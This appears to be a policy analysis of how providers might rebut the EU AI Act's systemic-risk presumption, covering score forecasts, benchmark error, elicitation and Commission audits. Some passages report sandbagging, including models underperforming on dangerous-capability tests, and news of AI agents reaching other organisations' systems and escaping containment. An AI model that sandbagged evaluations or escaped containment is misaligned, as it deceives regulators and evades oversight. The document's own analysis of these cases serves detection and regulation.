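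Providers need forecasts because they may have to notify the European Commission before training starts. Erben and colleagues suggest that this duty should arise when a developer commits the resources for the main training run. At that point the developer can only test smaller models. The Commission accepts forecast benchmark results, "for example based on scaling analyses", but its Guidelines do not specify a method or an acceptable margin of error.

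### From small models to a predicted score

The usual method has two steps. The developer trains several small models with the same recipe and fits a curve to their loss (their errors in predicting text). It then fits another curve that converts loss into a benchmark score:

loss = h + c / C^γ

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(m − loss)))

C is training compute, and h is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. The numbers c and γ determine how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute increases. A model whose loss equals m gets half the questions right, and k determines how steeply the score rises as loss falls.

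Suppose our company, which plans a run of 1.8×10^25 FLOP, trains three small models and gets these hypothetical results on a benchmark with open-ended questions:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8×10^21 | 2.400 | 1% |
| 1.8×10^22 | 2.240 | 5% |
| 1.8×10^23 | 2.112 | 17% |
| 1.8×10^25 (forecast) | 1.928 | 56% |

The loss falls by 0.160 and then by 0.128, so the second drop is 80% as large as the first. If that ratio holds, the next two tenfold increases in compute should lower the loss by another 0.102 and 0.082, to 1.928. With k = 10 and m = 1.95, the second curve fits the three measured scores and predicts a score of 56% for the planned run. The small models together take about 1% of the planned run's compute.

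An error of 0.2% in the predicted loss would change the forecast by only about one point. The steepness of the second curve matters much more. If k is 8 or 12, the company can adjust m so that the curve stays within 1.5 points of all three measured scores, a difference that chance alone could easily produce on a test with 300 questions. But the forecast is then 46% or 64%, so the company should report that whole range, not just the middle figure.

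Suppose the weakest model that the Commission counts among the most advanced scores 75% in March. The top of the company's forecast band is 64%, which is 11 points lower, so the forecast supports the rebuttal. If that reference model scored 60% instead, the forecast would leave the question open.

Better models will probably have overtaken the reference by the time the company releases its own. If the company releases in September and the weakest leading model then scores 83%, the expected gap will have grown from 19 points to 27. The company cannot count the extra eight points, because the Commission compares models at the time of notification. This means nobody has to forecast competitors' progress, which is also hard to predict. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how a mid-January forecast of AI agents' time horizon on software tasks already looked clearly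 too conservative by early March.

### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Researchers can predict loss very accurately. Marin, an open research project, forecast the final loss of a 10^23 FLOP model to within 0.2% before training it. The forecast took 300 times less compute than the run, according to marin-community's model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. Marin later registered a forecast loss of 2.252 for another model of that scale, and the actual loss was lower, as Liang reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026).

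A model's score on a multiple-choice benchmark depends on its loss and also on how much probability it gives each wrong answer. A larger model may raise the probability of the right answer from 10% to 30% but still get the question wrong because it gives 35% to one of the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, by checking how closely the result on each question followed training compute. For the logarithm of the right answer's probability, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. For that probability relative to the other listed answers, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%, and for plain accuracy it was lower still.

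Scores on many benchmarks do not improve smoothly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found predictable improvement in only 18. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse as models improved at predicting text. The pattern also depended on the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, for example, rose and fell in one set of models but improved steadily in another. Our company therefore cannot assume that a curve that predicted scores for another developer's model will do so for its own.

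Ruan and colleagues had more success in 2024 by using their combined capability score instead of loss. They fitted curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4×10^22 FLOP and accurately predicted the results of 30 larger ones, even on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly. They also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, again with good results.

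However, this method predicts a model's score on a hard benchmark from the same model's scores on easier ones. Predictions from training compute alone were much less accurate. An untrained model has no scores, so the provider would first have to extrapolate the capability score from its own smaller models. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues still described predicting capability from scaling laws as "elusive".

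### How large are the errors?

Three newer studies test other methods. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) skip the loss and predict the score Q directly from compute, with the formula −log(Q) = A / C^α. They argue that errors in the two-step method compound. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extrapolate from a model's earlier scores and losses. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give small models hints so that they can solve at least some problems in a hard benchmark.

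| Method | Test | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct formula (Krajewski and colleagues) | 12 benchmarks, up to 6.7 times more compute | 2.0 on average, 5.6 on GSM8K |
| Neural network (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*) | 66 tasks | 2.0 on average, against 3.6 for logistic curves |
| Ordinary curve (van Adrichem and colleagues) | largest models in several families, hard benchmarks | 21 (median) |
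| Curve with hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | the same | 4.3 (median) |

The tests differ in difficulty. Krajewski and colleagues left out small models that scored less than five points above chance, and they extrapolated over a fairly short distance. Van Adrichem and colleagues focused on cases where some small models score near zero, which provides almost no information for fitting an ordinary curve. In the worst case, a curve based on two small Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% on AIME, a mathematics competition, for a larger model that scored 12%.

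Providers will often face this harder problem, because the benchmarks that still separate the leading models are usually too difficult for small models. On most of the benchmarks that small models can do, the leading models already score close to the maximum.

Hints get around this by making the same benchmark easier. In one version, the tester shows the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. On GSM8K, Marin's models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 10^22 FLOP. With half the words visible, even models trained with 9×10^18 FLOP scored above 7%. The researchers then fit a single curve to all the results, which in simplified form is

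score = σ(a × log(C) + b × H + d)

where H is the amount of help, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and a, b and d are fitted numbers. Setting H to zero gives the forecast without hints.

In another version, a stronger model helps to choose each word of the answer. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, this version predicted the GSM8K score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute to within three points of the true score, 25.9%. An ordinary curve that included models of up to 10^22 FLOP was still 12 points too low. In a rebuttal, underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they make the model look weaker than it will be.

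The number of small models also affects the error. Marin trained its small models several times from different random starting points, and the average error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 with one model of each size. Our company trained only one model of each size, so its band should probably be wider than 46% to 64%.

None of these tests shows that a provider can make such forecasts at the scale where the presumption applies. The largest Marin model was trained with 10^23 FLOP, and our company's model will take 180 times as much. To extrapolate no further than Krajewski and colleagues did, the company would have to train a pilot model with 2.7×10^24 FLOP, or 15% of the compute for the main run. Using hints also requires a correct worked solution to every problem.

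### What the forecasts leave out

Many of these curves describe models straight after pre-training. Developers then improve the models, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared thousands of models before and after such training. The pre-trained models came fairly close to the best finished ones on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but were far behind on MATH-level-5.

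The gains from later training also change over time. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only the top 2% of models of a given size would exceed. For models with 13 billion parameters, this score rose from 3% to 94% on MATH-level-5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro over the period covered by their data, which ends in late 2025. A provider that relied on an old curve for mathematics would have badly underestimated its model.

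An upper estimate of a model's benchmark scores suits a rebuttal better than an average, because the Commission needs to know how good the model could become. For a base model trained with 10^24 FLOP, Zhang and colleagues put the upper estimate at 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH-level-5. Their curves for older models remained reliable for the next generation, except in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, following instructions. But they based these curves on models with public parameters, so a company with better private methods might exceed them.

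The provider could also put its small models through the planned reinforcement learning and extrapolate from their results. This would be better than ignoring later training, but it could still understate how much the large model will gain. A small model that never solves a task gives the training nothing to reinforce, while a large one that sometimes succeeds may improve quickly.

Reasoning at run time creates a similar problem. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to models that make several attempts at each programming task. They used it to predict the share of HumanEval tasks that a model would solve at least once, with an average error of 2.8 points. A provider can include some run-time compute in its forecast if it fixes the number of attempts in advance. The formula does not cover long chains of reasoning, web searches or tools that let a model run and correct its own code.

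The reference model's score depends on the same settings, which developers often do not publish. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists reported scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, but no run-time settings for most of them. Our company should therefore run its own tests of the reference model.

### Accepting a forecast provisionally

The Commission could accept a forecast provisionally and replace it with measurements as they become available. For our company, the stages might be:

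| Stage | Evidence | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| March, notification | registered forecast with an error band | provisional acceptance if the whole band is well below the reference |
| About 24 April, 10^25 FLOP | scores of the partly trained model | continue or withdraw the acceptance |
| Mid-May, end of pre-training | scores of the full pre-trained model | the same |
| Before release | scores after all further training, with reasoning and tools | final decision |

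This is a proposal. There is no public sign that the Commission works this way, but its willingness to set conditions for reassessment seems to allow it.

Registering a forecast means filing it before training, along with the small models' results, the fitted curves, the benchmarks and the test settings. Marin has done something similar in research by publishing predictions in advance, as have Ruan and colleagues. A provider could still choose the method that gives the lowest forecast, but the Commission could later compare the forecast with the measured score and use the result to decide how far to trust the provider's next forecast.

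The provider should also have to report its measured scores at every stage, whether or not they match the forecast. It currently has to notify again only about substantial changes and errors, so without this requirement it would decide for itself whether a higher score is important enough to report.

The April test would be particularly useful because it comes just as the duties under Article 55 would begin. By then the company would have a partly trained model that had used 10^25 FLOP, and would need to extrapolate only 1.8-fold, compared with 100-fold from its largest small model. The partly trained model would probably score somewhat lower than a finished one with the same compute, because developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of training, which improves its scores. A method like the one in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, which uses a model's earlier scores,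 might help correct for this.

A mistaken acceptance could do harm before anyone corrects it. The company would have no Article 55 duty to protect the model during training, so a thief might steal one far more capable than forecast. If the company published the parameters, it could not take them back. The Commission should therefore make provisional acceptance conditional on receiving the final scores before any release.

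## How can benchmark scores mislead the decision?

Once a model is finished, its provider can replace forecasts with measured scores, but the scores can be wrong too. Chance can reverse the ranking of two models with similar performance, and a badly run test can make a strong model look useless. A provider may also want its model to look weak.

Developers normally want high scores, which attract customers and investors. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a paper for the JRC by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), reviews about 100 publications on the weaknesses of benchmarks. Most of the gaming it describes is meant to make models look better. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on compute to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI.

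A provider seeking a rebuttal has the opposite incentive. It gains if its own model scores low, and also if the reference model scores high, because its case rests on the gap between them:

measured gap = true gap + error in the reference model's score − error in the provider's score

Suppose the reference model should score 70% and the provider's model 62%. If the reference model's published score is 3 points too high and the provider's score for its own model is 5 points too low, the measured gap is 16 points instead of 8.

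### How much of a gap could be chance?

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions that its designers could have asked. Another set of equal difficulty would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

Here p is the share of questions the model gets right and N is the number of questions. GPT-4o got 43.9% of the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond right, so its standard error is 3.5 percentage points. The JRC formula multiplies this score by 3.27, which turns 3.5 points into 0.115 on the combined score. The same calculation for all four benchmarks gives:

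| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4o's score | Standard error (points) | Effect on the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | 73.5% | 0.4 | 0.010 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 43.9% | 3.5 | 0.115 |
| MATH-level-5 | about 1,300 | 47.6% | 1.4 | 0.032 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90.2% | 2.3 | 0.046 |

If the errors are independent, the standard error of the combined score is √(0.010² + 0.115² + 0.032² + 0.046²), or about 0.13. Most of this error comes from GPQA-diamond, where one question counts as much as 76 questions in MMLU-Pro. Mistral Large scores 0.05 below GPT-4o, and four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond would have put it ahead.

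To compare two models, we need the standard error of the difference between their scores. Both models answered the same questions, so an easy set raises both scores, and the error is smaller than the 0.18 or so we would expect from separate sets. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the error of the difference is usually about as large as the error of one model's score, which is 0.13 here.

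If Mistral Large and GPT-4o were equally capable, a gap of at least 0.05 would therefore appear about 70% of the time, so this gap doesn't show that either model is more capable. A gap has to exceed about 0.25 to meet the usual 95% standard. Llama 3.1 405B is 0.47 behind GPT-4o, well over that minimum. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B are too close to call, although Qwen2.5-72B was counted as above the threshold.

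The AI Act compares models' capabilities, so their accuracy on similar questions in general matters more than their accuracy on these 198 questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes these two kinds of accuracy. A provider could correctly say that there is no sampling error in which model got more of the 198 questions right, but there is sampling error when those results are used to estimate general accuracy.

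Averaging several runs of a test reduces the error that arises because models answer the same question differently each time, but not the error from the choice of questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much error as the variation in answers. If it contributed exactly half as much, the three runs in the JRC protocol would reduce the standard error from 0.13 to about 0.09. The gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o would still be too small to be meaningful.

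Treating three runs of the 198 GPQA-diamond questions as 594 separate questions would give a standard error of 2.0 points, which is too low. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) provides formulas that correct for this. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, the corrected error can be more than three times the uncorrected one.

When another AI model grades the answers on a benchmark, the score also depends on which model does the grading and how the tester words the grading instructions, which adds another source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in the applications it examined.

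Small test sets are a particular problem when evaluating agents. If testers use only 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, as Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, the standard error for a model that solves half the tasks rises from 2.2 to 7.1 percentage points. A provider's model would then have to trail by about 14 points for the gap to reach two standard errors.

In a rebuttal, the provider should bear the remaining uncertainty because it has to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. With GPT-4o as the reference model, the provider's model would then need to score below about 0.74 instead of 0.99. If the Commission used the same benchmarks to designate a model, the Commission would have to justify the decision, so the margin for uncertainty should favour the provider.

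### When the test fails to bring out the ability

Random variation usually moves a score by a few points, but bad test conditions can change it by much more. DeepSeek-R1, which kept running out of tokens, ranks 31st of the 33 models in the JRC table, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, ranks fifth. DeepSeek-R1 scored 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, where random guessing among the four options would give about 25%. A score so far below random guessing is a sign that the test failed to measure the model's ability.

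QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, shows a similar pattern. It scored 80.5% on HumanEval but 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. Hobbhahn and colleagues do not explain this result. Their three-step procedure would exclude both models at the first step.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of a token limit directly. The experiment gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, the same 1,319 school mathematics problems under different limits and kept everything else the same:

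| Maximum tokens per answer | Answers cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Nobody would take the first result seriously, but a score of 52% looks plausible unless the tester also reports that more than half the answers were cut off. Models that reason at length need much higher token limits. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, the model's score under a 256-token limit fell to 8.4% because the reasoning used all the tokens.

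A model's score also depends on the software around it and can change with the wording of the questions. Verma scored one fixed set of answers with three rules for finding the final number in the text, and the results ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. Verma also cites a study in which the same model's score varied by 16.6 points across five programs for running it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem drastically shifted performance.

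Hobbhahn and colleagues think that providers are unlikely to underelicit their models on question-and-answer benchmarks, because the proposed protocol is so detailed. This seems too optimistic, because the protocol fixes the prompt style, the randomness of the answers and the number of runs, but not the token limit, which spoiled DeepSeek-R1's result. They concede that underelicitation is easier on agent benchmarks, where the protocol would give each model a command line, Python and a file-editing tool but wouldn't require the best possible setup.

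Large token budgets help on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Scores rose by 12 points on average, or by 8 points when the models were not told whether their answers were right. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, ten times the usual budget also added 12 points, though the researchers used only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, a medical benchmark, larger budgets added only about 0.3 points.

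The scoring method somewhat inflates these gains. The models could submit many answers, and the researchers gave credit if any of them was correct. A model that found the right answer and then abandoned it would get full credit, although a user might receive the wrong one. Still, a provider that reported only the score at 64,000 tokens would omit information the Commission needs.

### What if the provider wants a low score?

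Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". Eriksson and colleagues give avoiding safety regulation as one possible motive. A provider could make its model less capable on a benchmark, or test a capable model in a way that lowers its score. The temptation is greatest when the model scores slightly above the threshold, since a model far above it would need an implausibly large drop in its score.

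Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, because customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model. That should work for a company that competes on public leaderboards, but it will work less well for one that files its scores confidentially or sells to a few large customers who run their own tests.

A developer's reputation also depends less on benchmarks that customers no longer follow. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without published scores on MMLU or MATH-500, which are closely related to two benchmarks in the JRC basket. A developer would probably not lose many sales over a bad result on such a test.

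A single benchmark can have a lot of influence on the combined score. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scores 1.34, which is 0.34 above GPT-4o's line. It would fall below the line if just one of its results dropped by this much:

| Benchmark | Drop needed (points) |
|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | 10.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 13.2 |
| MATH-level-5 | 15.0 |
| HumanEval | 17.4 |

This calculation is hypothetical, and nothing suggests that Google has done it. An 11-point drop on GPQA-diamond would mean 22 more wrong answers. That is more than three standard errors, so chance would rarely cause it. But the Commission would see only the score of 42.5%, not the drop, and the score would not look odd because all four results would be within about three points of Qwen2.5-72B's actual results.

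A larger basket reduces this influence. With 12 equally weighted benchmarks and a similar spread of scores, the drop on GPQA-diamond would have to be about three times as large, or 32 points, which would be much easier to notice.

For a provider arguing that its model poses little risk, the tests of dangerous abilities matter most. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which leading models did badly on such tests while keeping their usual scores on tests of harmless abilities. A low score on, say, a biological weapons test may therefore not be genuine even if the model's general benchmark results are normal.

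It may be impossible to tell from a low score whether the provider was dishonest or just careless, but the Commission should not need to know this to classify the model. If there is good evidence that the model can do better, the low score should not count, whatever the reason for it. Intent matters more if the Commission wants to impose a fine.

### Does the benchmark measure the right thing?

Even an accurate score may mislead if the test does not measure the ability it is supposed to measure. The degree to which a test does this is called "construct validity". Eriksson and colleagues give the example of a medical AI model that seemed good at recognising collapsed lungs on X-rays. In fact, it had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%.

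A common problem with language models is contamination, where the training data contains the benchmark questions or close copies of them. In 2023, researchers gave GPT-4 programming problems from Codeforces, a competition website. It regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published later, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier ones. Developers often don't check for contamination or don't report it. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 30 models, only nine of which came with information about overlap between training and test data.

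Few benchmarks come with strong evidence of validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. Only 53% of the accompanying papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some benchmarks have a subtler bias. AIME, a mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a high score does not show that a model can handle awkward ones.

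Strong benchmark results do not always carry over to unfamiliar tasks or actual use. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with high scores on reasoning benchmarks struggled with tasks in invented languages, and gives poor construct validity as the most plausible explanation. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment to NIST from researchers at Princeton University, cites growing evidence that AI agents perform worse in actual use than on benchmarks.

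Even so, a benchmark that measures reasoning poorly can still rank models in the right order. Hobbhahn and colleagues rely on this when they argue that rankings tend to hold across benchmarks. But the study they cite concerns image recognition, where the models all do much the same job. Language models differ more, since one developer may focus on programming and another on conversation, so a badly chosen benchmark could favour one developer's models over the other's.

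Kearns raises a more specific objection to the JRC method. In a large set of results from models with public parameters, the main factor behind benchmark scores mostly reflected model size. If the combined score largely measures size, it is not independent evidence about a model that the law already presumes capable because of its compute, and a large but inefficient model might score too high. The JRC method also uses principal component analysis, which does not account for measurement error.

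This is a serious concern for the method in general, but it applies only partly to the JRC table. DeepSeek-V3 scores higher than Llama 3.1 405B in that table despite using far less training compute, so the combined score must reflect something besides scale.

GPQA-diamond's saturation index of 0.97 depends on a default setting that Akhtar and colleagues chose, which replaces the number of questions with its square root so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. GPQA-diamond's 198 questions therefore count as only 14. Counting all 198 lowers the index to between 0.6 and 0.7, or "moderate". Across their 60 benchmarks, this change left only 18% in the same category, although their ranking by saturation stayed much the same. The index is a useful warning, but the Commission should not write a cutoff such as 0.9 into a legal rule.

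They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the best models have similar scores that are still far from the maximum. If the top five models all score about 30%, the test may be too small or too noisy to separate them, or they may all lack the same ability. A provider whose model scores 28% on such a benchmark has not shown that the model is less capable than those five.

A low score on a general benchmark does not rule out dangerous abilities, as Vanschoren warns. Conversely, several popular safety benchmarks, including GPQA, correlate strongly with general capability, according to a study cited by Eriksson and colleagues. A provider that submits GPQA results as evidence of both weak capability and low risk may therefore be presenting the same fact twice.

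### Which errors favour the provider?

An error favours the provider if it makes the model look further behind the leading models than it is, and the regulator if it makes the model look closer, because the model then stays in the systemic-risk class.

| Error | Effect on the measured gap | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's model runs out of tokens | wider | provider |
| Both models have too few tokens | often narrower | regulator |
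| The provider's model has seen the questions | narrower | regulator |
| The reference model has seen the questions | wider | provider |
| The benchmark is saturated | narrower | regulator |
| The provider holds its model back | wider | provider |
| The benchmark omits the model's strongest field | wider | provider |
| Chance | either | either |

Testing two models with the same small budget can hide a newer model's advantage. In the UK study, newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. This casts doubt on Hobbhahn and colleagues' assumption that equal conditions are enough to measure relative differences. A provider with a genuinely weaker model should therefore ask for large budgets for both models, even though its own score will rise too.

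A provider has a strong incentive to find errors that make its model look more capable, because they support the presumption of systemic risk. If the model had seen the test questions, for example, the provider could explain this and submit results on new ones. It has much less reason to look for errors that make the model look less capable. Those are more likely to go unnoticed, so the Commission should concentrate on them, starting with poor elicitation. A low score caused by a bad setting may be an honest mistake that nobody at the company was motivated to catch.

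### What should a benchmark pass before it carries legal weight?

The selection criteria that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose do not require evidence that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to, or that it has enough questions to distinguish the models in dispute. The criteria treat more than 100 citations as a sign of acceptance, but Eriksson and colleagues warn that a benchmark can become a standard just because researchers cite the popular model it was released with. Three of the people who wrote that warning also edited the study by Hobbhahn and colleagues.

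Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for designing benchmarks that can also serve to assess existing ones. Combined with the evidence on sampling, elicitation and saturation, it suggests these requirements for legal use:

- The designers define the ability they want to measure and explain why the tasks represent it.
- The benchmark has enough questions for the gap that matters. If models score around 50%, a 5-point gap is statistically significant only with at least 384 questions. To detect a true 5-point gap four times out of five, the benchmark needs about 780.
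- The leading models are still far enough from the maximum to tell them apart.
- Testers know how scores change with the token budget, tools and prompts, and almost no answers are cut off.
- Models get similar scores on new questions of the same kind, which makes memorisation unlikely.
- Experts have examined the wrong answers to check that the model was at fault, not the question or the scoring.
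- Results agree with other tests of the same ability and help to predict performance on real work.
- There is a rule for revising or retiring the benchmark.

The check on wrong answers is easy to neglect. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including incorrect answer keys and overlap with training data. They also cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, which is in the JRC basket, sometimes rejects working solutions. The guidance on automated tests in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) includes elicitation experiments and a debugging stage, which might have caught the failure with DeepSeek-R1.

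GPQA-diamond would not meet all these requirements. With 198 questions, it can distinguish two models that score around 50% only if their scores are at least 7 points apart, and the leading models now score close together near the top. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a saturated benchmark may be useful as a coarse filter, so GPQA-diamond could still have a limited role.

A provider should be able to submit a benchmark that fails some of these checks if it explains which ones and why the result is still informative. The Commission can then weigh the result against the other evidence. A benchmark that the Commission writes into a delegated act should pass every check, because it could determine the classification of models whose providers had no part in choosing it.

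## How could the Commission audit a provider's evidence?

The Commission could rerun a provider's benchmarks, test the model on questions the provider has never seen, and compare the declared training compute with hardware records. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents and access to models, but it does not appear to have published a procedure for auditing rebuttals.

The Commission may rarely need to force a provider to cooperate. The provider has to call the presumption into question, so if it refuses to let anyone test its model, the Commission can find its evidence insufficient and keep the model classified as one with systemic risk.

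### What can the Commission demand?

Article 91 of the AI Act (Better Regulation) lets the Commission request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, *Article 92* (European Commission) allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member state representatives. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, but only if the model is in the systemic-risk class.

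Neither article mentions rebuttals. A model that crosses the compute threshold stays classified as having systemic risk while its provider waits for a decision, so the power to investigate systemic risks should cover it. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the model loses that classification, and the AI Office can then evaluate it only to check compliance. The Commission should therefore test the model before it decides, or make later access a condition of acceptance.

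The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 makes the right of access quite strong. The Commission may ask for the model's weights (its parameters), its source code and access to the servers that run it. It can request the same access as the provider's own employees, and more if the evaluation requires it. It can set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot stall an evaluation with a slow connection. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, which would otherwise reveal the test questions.

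A provider that refuses access or ignores an information request risks a fine. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also lists supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" as grounds for a fine. This appears in the same point as ignoring a request, so it is unclear whether it covers claims that a provider volunteers in a rebuttal. The Commission could avoid this uncertainty by asking the provider to confirm its main results in reply to a formal Article 91 request.

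Under Article 90, the scientific panel can issue qualified alerts. According to the recital that Springlex reproduces, the panel should send one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for classification. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf.

### How has the AI Office used these powers?

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August 2026, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies.

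Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models.

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions after their AI agents gained access to other organisations' systems in the summer. It had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the scientific panel contributed questions. The questions covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

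These requests show that the AI Office is willing to seek information that a provider has not volunteered. An audit would rely most on the office's power to test models under Article 92, but there is no public sign that it has used this power.

Critics doubt that the office has enough staff or acts quickly enough. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. He called on the office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission has since sounded firmer. A spokesman said in September that it could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

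### Auditing one rebuttal

Suppose our company has finished training its model with 1.8×10^25 FLOP and reports a score of 62% on a benchmark with 1,000 questions. The reference model scores 75%, so the reported gap is 13 points. An audit of this result could have seven steps, which differ in how firmly law or practice supports them:

| Step | Legal support | Proposals and existing practice |
|---|---|---|
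| Fix the test protocol | the Commission can set technical conditions for access | proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues; independent testers such as METR publish their methods |
| Confirm which model is being tested | access to weights and servers | no established procedure for rebuttals |
| Rerun the benchmarks | power to evaluate | Epoch AI and Vals AI run benchmarks themselves |
| Add hidden questions | power to switch off logging | proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues; METR keeps some tasks private |
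| Try stronger elicitation | ban on constraints that impede the evaluation | the UK's AI Security Institute tests models with larger token budgets |
| Compare with marketing and internal results | information requests | no established procedure for rebuttals |
| Report the uncertainty | duty to give reasons for the decision | Epoch AI and METR publish error ranges |

The Act does not require the Commission to take any of these steps before it decides on a rebuttal.

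The Commission and the company should agree on the test settings, including the version of the reference model and the token limit, before either sees a score. Otherwise, each could choose the settings that suit it. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator supply ready-made code for every benchmark in a single framework, such as Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software.

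The company might, by mistake or on purpose, have tested a weaker version of the model than the one it will release. If the Commission has the tested version's weights, it can calculate their hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one parameter does, and compare it with the hash of the released version. This works only if the company tested the final version, because any further training changes the hash.

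Confirming which model is being tested is harder through an API, because the Commission sees only the answers. The provider could recognise the Commission's account and send the Commission's questions to a weaker model. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Once the model is on sale, the Commission could check for this by repeating some tests from ordinary customer accounts.

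Before rerunning the benchmarks, the Commission should ask for the provider's full test records, including every answer. It could then check with little work whether answers were cut off or the scoring software rejected correct ones. Suppose the records look normal, but the Commission's own run with the same settings gives 71%, which differs from the provider's score by 9 points. Both runs use the same questions, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.1 points. The difference is more than four times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

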